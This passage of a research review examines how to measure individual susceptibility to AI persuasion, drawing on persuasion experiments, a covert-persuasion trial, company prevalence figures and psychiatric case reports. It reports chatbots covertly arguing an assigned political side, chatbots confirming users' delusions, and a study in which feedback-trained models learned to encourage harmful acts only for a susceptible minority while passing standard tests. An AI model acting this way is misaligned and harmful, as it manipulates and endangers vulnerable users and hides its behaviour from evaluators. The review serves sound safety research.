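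This calculation assumes that susceptibility is normally distributed, which is in doubt when researchers are looking for a heavy tail. A standard deviation of 6 also fits a population in which 1% of people move by 60 points every time and the rest never move. With shrinkage, the estimate for someone in that 1% would be about 29 points, half the true figure. Researchers should therefore plot people's averages as well as estimate their variance. After five conversations, the susceptible 1% would average around 60 points and nearly everyone else would be within 15 points of zero.

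### Five conversations with the same advisor

The reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, whose questionnaire results appear in the previous section, come close to this design. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

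The researchers varied how often the AI advisor was right in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how often the advisor persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor right before | Right half the time | Wrong before |
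|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: questions people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: questions people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: questions people were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: questions people were confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: questions people were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied less on an advisor that had been wrong. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. That experiment assigned feedback at random, so it gives better evidence of what feedback does than a comparison of the first two experiments.

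These results also show why five conversations aren't five independent tests of the same trait. In the first experiment, an always-correct advisor persuaded 80% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. An always-wrong advisor persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. Two equally susceptible people could therefore get very different scores because their advisors had different track records.

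Carry-over can also make one person's results too similar. The AI could refer back to all its earlier conversations with a participant and had instructions to build rapport. If it happened to make a good impression in the first conversation, that could help it in the other four, and the benefit would appear in the model as the participant's susceptibility. The AI also gave up its assigned position more often in fifth conversations (9.0%) than in first ones (0.8%), and it rarely persuaded anyone when it did.

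Each participant had five conversations, but the advisor tried to change their answer in only three, which limits how much the experiments can show about each person. In the other two, both among the first four, the advisor supported the participant's existing answer. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, three conversations give a reliability of 0.36. The two supportive conversations aren't neutral controls, because the advisor was still arguing for an answer.

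Jones and colleagues allow for differences between participants in some of their statistical models, but they don't report how much participants varied in how easily they were persuaded. They report variation between participants only for the advisor's tactics, such as flattery. They have published their data, so other researchers could estimate the unreported variance.

### Four conversations per person, with some neutral ones

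*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments that comes closer still to the ideal design. They compared AI with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the experiments on policy attitudes, participants talked to an AI or a person who argued for a policy, or to an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. AI moved attitudes about 14 points more than the neutral chat did, and elite competitive debaters moved them about 8 points more.

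The three experiments on attitudes included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, an average of four each. The last experiment, on charitable donations, allowed one conversation per person. In the first two attitude experiments, about 13% of conversations were neutral. If the software randomized each conversation independently, a person with four conversations had about a 44% chance of at least one neutral one. The data should therefore include many people who had both neutral and non-neutral conversations.

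In their main analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues don't test whether the same people changed their views in conversation after conversation. Their statistical model includes a separate term for each participant, but this term is the same after persuasive and neutral conversations, so it captures a general tendency to give higher or lower second ratings than expected. To measure susceptibility, the model would also need to let the difference between persuasive and neutral conversations vary from person to person.

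The researchers did run this kind of analysis on the persuaders. After allowing for noise, the average effects of human persuaders of the same type had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Without shrinkage, three of the 318 individual persuaders' estimates were significantly higher than the AI's average, but chance alone could have produced about 16. The same method could show whether the people who seem easiest to persuade are exceptional, and the researchers have published the data needed to reproduce their results.

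### Whether large shifts last

Repeated conversations show whether the same people keep changing their beliefs, and a later rating of the same belief shows whether a change lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

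AI's average effect therefore shrank to about a seventh of its original size. Everyone may have kept about a seventh of their shift, or one person in seven may have kept their whole shift while the rest kept none. The main results don't show separately what happened to the people who moved furthest.

Following up only the people whose ratings rose a lot would give results that are hard to interpret, because their ratings will fall back on average even if the chatbot's effect is permanent. This is regression to the mean. Selecting people for a large rise tends to pick those whose first rating was too low and whose second was too high. The error in the second rating disappears at follow-up, but the error in the first remains because researchers measure both changes from that rating.

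The next table shows what would happen to people in the running example who rose by at least 23.5 points, the cutoff for reliable change. The calculations assume that the retest noise comes entirely from independent errors of equal size in each rating.

| Group | Average rise right after | Rise at follow-up, effect permanent | Rise at follow-up, effect gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 28 | 14 | 14 |
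| A: everyone +3 | 28 | 16 | 13 |
| C: 10% +30 | 34 | 28 | 6 |
| D: 5% +60 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The controls' beliefs never changed, but half of their apparent rise would remain months later. In population A, the chatbot moved everyone by 3 points and nothing faded. A researcher might still conclude that large shifts had faded by almost half and that 16 points had lasted. A repeated baseline, with two ratings before the conversation, would solve part of the problem if researchers used one to select people and measured lasting change from the other.

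A safer approach is to use exceedance curves to compare the whole treated group with the whole control group at follow-up. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, which researchers lose when they select people by how they responded. Suppose the average effect in population D also shrank to a seventh, or 0.4 points. If each of the 50 people kept a seventh of their shift, almost nobody would still be 50 points above their first rating. If seven of them kept their whole shift, about 6 people in 1,000 would be.

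Real follow-ups are less clear-cut, because ratings drift more over several months than over a few minutes. About 31% of the participants in the attitude experiments also didn't take part in the follow-up. Return rates were similar whether people had talked to an AI or a human, which supports the comparison between the two. But, like dropout during an experiment, these absences are a bigger problem for counting large shifts than for estimating the average.

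Researchers also can't ethically leave people with false beliefs to see how long the beliefs last. Jones and colleagues gave participants the correct answers at the end, and the chemtrails participant talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the theory. Any later rating from these people would reflect the correction as well as the original persuasion.

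## Ordinary use: uneven exposure and rare severe cases

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers arranged the participants' conversations with a persuasive chatbot. In ordinary use, people choose when to talk to a chatbot and what to talk about. Many never encounter a persuasive message, while a few spend weeks in conversations that reinforce a single belief. An average over all users combines these different amounts of exposure, and it can look reassuring even if one person in a thousand is seriously harmed.

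### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built on two commercial models. After about four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

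For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

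Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). One open conversation moved them 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no version of one policy question, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The choice of models doesn't explain the small covert effect. In a pre-launch trial with 1,000 other people, open conversations with the same two models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations compared with a neutral conversation.

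### Dilution by non-exposure

The covert group's average includes many people whom the message never reached. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Some of the others saw it mentioned, but the chatbot never argued the assigned side to them. Being in the covert group made people who answered the final survey 51 percentage points more likely to have had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side.

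If the hidden instruction could affect attitudes only through those conversations, the average effect on the people it reached is the overall effect divided by the difference in exposure:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). This estimate may be slightly too high, because a mention that didn't clearly take the assigned side could also have influenced people. Dividing by the 60% who saw any mention gives 0.057.

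Lack of exposure explains only a small part of the gap. If the covert message had moved everyone it reached by 0.36 standard deviations, the group's average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18, five times the actual figure.

The covert message was also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert effect may also have faded before it was measured, since the final survey could come weeks after a covert conversation but immediately followed the open one. The table includes an estimate for the 24% of respondents whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before they finished the survey.

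| Group | Average effect (SD) | Estimated effect on those reached (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, all respondents | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Covert persuasion, opening in the last 7 days | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Covert persuasion, opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The pattern fits an effect that fades within days. But people who had talked about money or work the day before may already have been easier to persuade than other people.

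### Predicted exposure and trust

The effect did not increase with predicted exposure, which suggests that the rarity of persuasive conversations was not the main obstacle. Velez and colleagues predicted each person's exposure by rerunning conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction added and counting how often the chatbot argued its side. The top third of participants on this measure went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the bottom third had 0.78. For each additional standard deviation of predicted exposure, the effect changed by −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

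Despite this null result, small effects may still add up over many conversations. People in the covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so if every conversation had the same effect, each contributed about 0.028 standard deviations. The top third should then have moved about 0.03 further than the bottom third, or roughly 0.014 per standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is well inside the confidence interval. The result does rule out that each covert conversation was as persuasive as the open one, because the increase would then have been about 0.18.

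The differences between groups of people are just as uncertain. Trust in AI was the strongest personal predictor in the conspiracy experiments. In this study, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who didn't (p = 0.38). Judging from that p-value, the trusting group could have moved up to 0.13 standard deviations further than the others, or up to 0.05 less. Effects were also larger among people who had previously used the platform most heavily and among those who had used AI moderately before the study, but most of the subgroup differences could easily be due to chance.

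An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion can sometimes have a larger effect. For just over a week, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever users in one group mentioned social media, and to give users in another group a balanced account. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the basic income instruction. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later, and to 0.03 by the final survey, when it was no longer significant. The researchers hadn't preregistered this comparison.

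### What an average of 0.05 points could consist of

The basic income questions had five answer options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On that scale, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is about 0.05 points. The same average could come from 5% of the group (about 71 of 1,422 people) moving one point, or from 1.25% (about 18 people) moving four points, from one end of the scale to the other. Only about half the group had a conversation that argued the assigned side, so these people would be about 10% or 2.5% of that half.

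Nobody's answer can move by 0.05 points on a question with five options, so an average shift that small must come from a minority who changed their answers. But their beliefs may not have changed more than anyone else's. If everyone moved very slightly toward the chatbot's side, only people on the border between two options would choose a different one.

Velez and colleagues report averages for the whole sample, for subgroups and for successive weeks, but not the distribution of individual changes. Their data would be well suited to estimating it, because participants rated basic income up to six times before the hidden instruction took effect. Averaging those ratings would give a less noisy baseline, and exceedance curves for the covert and control groups could show whether a few people had moved several steps.

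### How rare a shift can be and still go unnoticed

Even with that analysis, a trial of this size could easily miss shifts that happen to one person in a thousand. Suppose a chatbot moves 0.1% of people up 60 points on a 0 to 100 scale and affects no one else. The mean then rises by 0.001 × 60, or 0.06 points. With the running example's 12 points of retest noise, a comparison of means would need more than 600,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

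Researchers could look for individual cases instead. If a shift happens to each person with probability p, the chance of finding none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 people, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If none of the n people in a study has a dramatic shift in belief, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. So if none of 3,000 people who talked to a chatbot had such a shift, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or a million people among a billion users. If nobody in the covert basic income group had one, the limit would be about 0.2%, or two million people in a billion.

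These limits assume that researchers can recognize every real case and that nothing else looks like one. In the earlier example of careless answering, about five in every 1,000 untreated people appeared to rise by at least 50 points. If the chatbot really moved one person in 1,000 by 60 points, it would add about 0.8 such cases per 1,000. Detecting that difference would take about 130,000 people per group.

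A limit from one kind of conversation also doesn't apply to other kinds. We would learn little about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day from a trial in which 3,000 people each talked to one for nine minutes.

### What companies detect in their users' conversations

AI companies can observe far more people, including heavy users, than any trial can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, such as preferring it to people in their lives. With 800 million weekly users, these shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

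The figures are based on the number of users whose messages OpenAI's system flags, and OpenAI warns that some flags are false positives. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false positives. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 90% of them but flags one in 2,000 other users. It would then flag about 0.07% of users, and only about a quarter of those would be real cases. The detector would also miss people who never mention their symptoms to the chatbot, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

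Even a perfect count of users with psychosis or mania wouldn't show how many of them ChatGPT had affected. Some had symptoms before they used it, and others would have developed them anyway. OpenAI gives no rate for similar people who don't use a chatbot, so there is no control group. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT requires using it, but attachment isn't a change in belief, and a lonely person might otherwise have become attached to something else.

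In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations. This category covers conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, whether or not the user believed it.

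About 720 conversations (0.048%) also contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because users don't always tell the chatbot what they came to believe or what they did.

These are shares of conversations, and the researchers couldn't link conversations by the same user. If everyone had ten conversations that week and no user had more than one of the 720, the share of users affected would be 0.48%. If a few people had dozens of such conversations each, that share could be well below 0.048%. The classifiers also made mistakes. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels.

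The transcripts suggest how beliefs might grow. The chatbot seldom invented the false belief. More often, users described a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. Most conversations of this kind escalated. But a transcript records only the conversation with the chatbot, so it can't show whether the same person would have become just as convinced by talking to a friend or reading a forum.

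Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Part of the increase coincided with new Claude models, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

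### Clinical reports of delusions

Psychiatrists have described individual patients in much more detail. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He recovered after a stay in a psychiatric ward, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

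This change is far larger than a few points on an attitude scale, and he had no earlier illness or drug use, which makes some other explanations less likely. But he might have become manic that spring without a chatbot, and the developing mania could have made him use ChatGPT more.

Other case reports have more obvious competing causes. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot had encouraged the idea, but she had also been losing sleep. In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, drug use triggered the patient's manic episode. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so it may have made the episode worse.

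Case reports cover only patients whom doctors noticed and chose to write about, so they can't show how common such cases are. Searches of medical records at least start with a defined group of patients. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%.

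In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, but it rarely set off new ones. In 21%, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no sign of generative AI use in their records, so people can have delusions about AI that didn't come from talking to it.

The 0.013% isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator includes many patients who never used one and the 28 cases include only people whose doctors had recorded their use. Psychiatric News also reports that the researchers used a rating system without clinical validation. Of the 28 patients, 24 came to the hospital after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. This timing is only weak evidence against the model, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbot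 use was growing quickly.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar Danish search that Østergaard worked on. Among 53,974 psychiatric patients, 38 (0.07%) had notes compatible with harm from chatbots, most often delusions that had become worse or more firmly held. That share is about five times the Vanderbilt one, but the Danish search also counted other kinds of harm, such as suicidality. The number of such notes rose over time, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors asking about chatbots.

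Researchers disagree about how much to infer from these reports. Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, and that the student's case supports the view that chatbots can also cause severe delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, argues that the reports can't establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid implying a cause.

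The case that chatbots worsen existing illness is stronger than the case that they cause new illness. Worsening is consistent with the Vanderbilt records and the transcripts in which a chatbot confirmed users' delusions. Advising people with psychosis or mania to be careful doesn't require proof of cause, because the advice has little downside and the possible harm is severe. None of this evidence shows how often chatbots cause delusions.

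### Training that singles out a susceptible minority

In the basic income experiment, the chatbot followed the same kind of instruction with everyone in the covert group. A model could also learn to treat a few users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model wrote replies, the simulated users gave them a thumbs up or down, and training made replies like those with a thumbs up more likely.

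In one set of therapy-like conversations, simulated users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave higher ratings to encouragement. Descriptions of the users' characters gave the model clues about which kind of user it was talking to. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It was not instructed to do this, but treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings from both.

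When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in these conversations.

An average over ordinary users could miss this behavior too. If such a model moved the 2% of users who are susceptible by 60 points and left everyone else alone, the mean would rise by only 1.2 points. A group of 500 participants would include about ten susceptible people.

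The main weakness of the evidence is that the users were simulated. One language model wrote their backgrounds and another produced their ratings. Williams and colleagues also measured the model's replies, so the results don't show that anyone's beliefs would change. Real people may give fewer clues about their susceptibility than these characters did, and it is hard to predict whose beliefs will change even with a full profile and transcript.

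However, ratings from real users support the assumption that some people reward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A company that trained directly on such ratings would risk making these conversations more common.

### What a small average rules out

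Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into long political arguments. They cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who bring up politics also tend to be politically engaged, and their views are usually harder to change.

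A company that pushed harder to persuade users might lose customers. Even the restrained basic income instruction made people rate the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The argument is strong for the scenario Velez and colleagues tested, in which a company secretly adds a political instruction to a general chatbot. A determined company could go further than two sentences per conversation or train its models to be more persuasive, and the social media pilot shows that a different instruction can have a larger effect. They acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But an election depends on net movement, so an average measured in ordinary use is the right kind of evidence.

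The average is less informative about a small number of severely affected people. On a 0 to 100 scale, the covert effect would be about 1.2 points. If nobody moved away from the chatbot's position, at most 2% of people could have moved by 60 points, or 4% if the true effect is at the top of its confidence interval. The trial would then rule out population D, where 5% of people move that far. But if 0.1% of people moved that far, they would account for only 0.06 of the 1.2 points.

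The exposure in the basic income trial was also very different from that in the clinical reports. The trial's chatbot briefly disagreed with people, usually on a subject they hadn't asked about, whereas in the reported delusions people returned to the same belief repeatedly and the chatbot agreed with them. Most users never have such conversations, so the average effect stays small even if those who do are harmed.

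OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by about 65%, but this figure doesn't measure what happened to users. Companies could test for rare effects on users by randomly giving some of them a changed model and counting how many people in each group later show signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a 10% fall in the weekly rate of 0.07% would take about 2.1 million users per group. That is too many for a survey experiment, but the two groups together would make up only about half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. False positives would make a real fall look smaller, and the result would apply only to the difference between the two models, not to the effect of using a chatbot.
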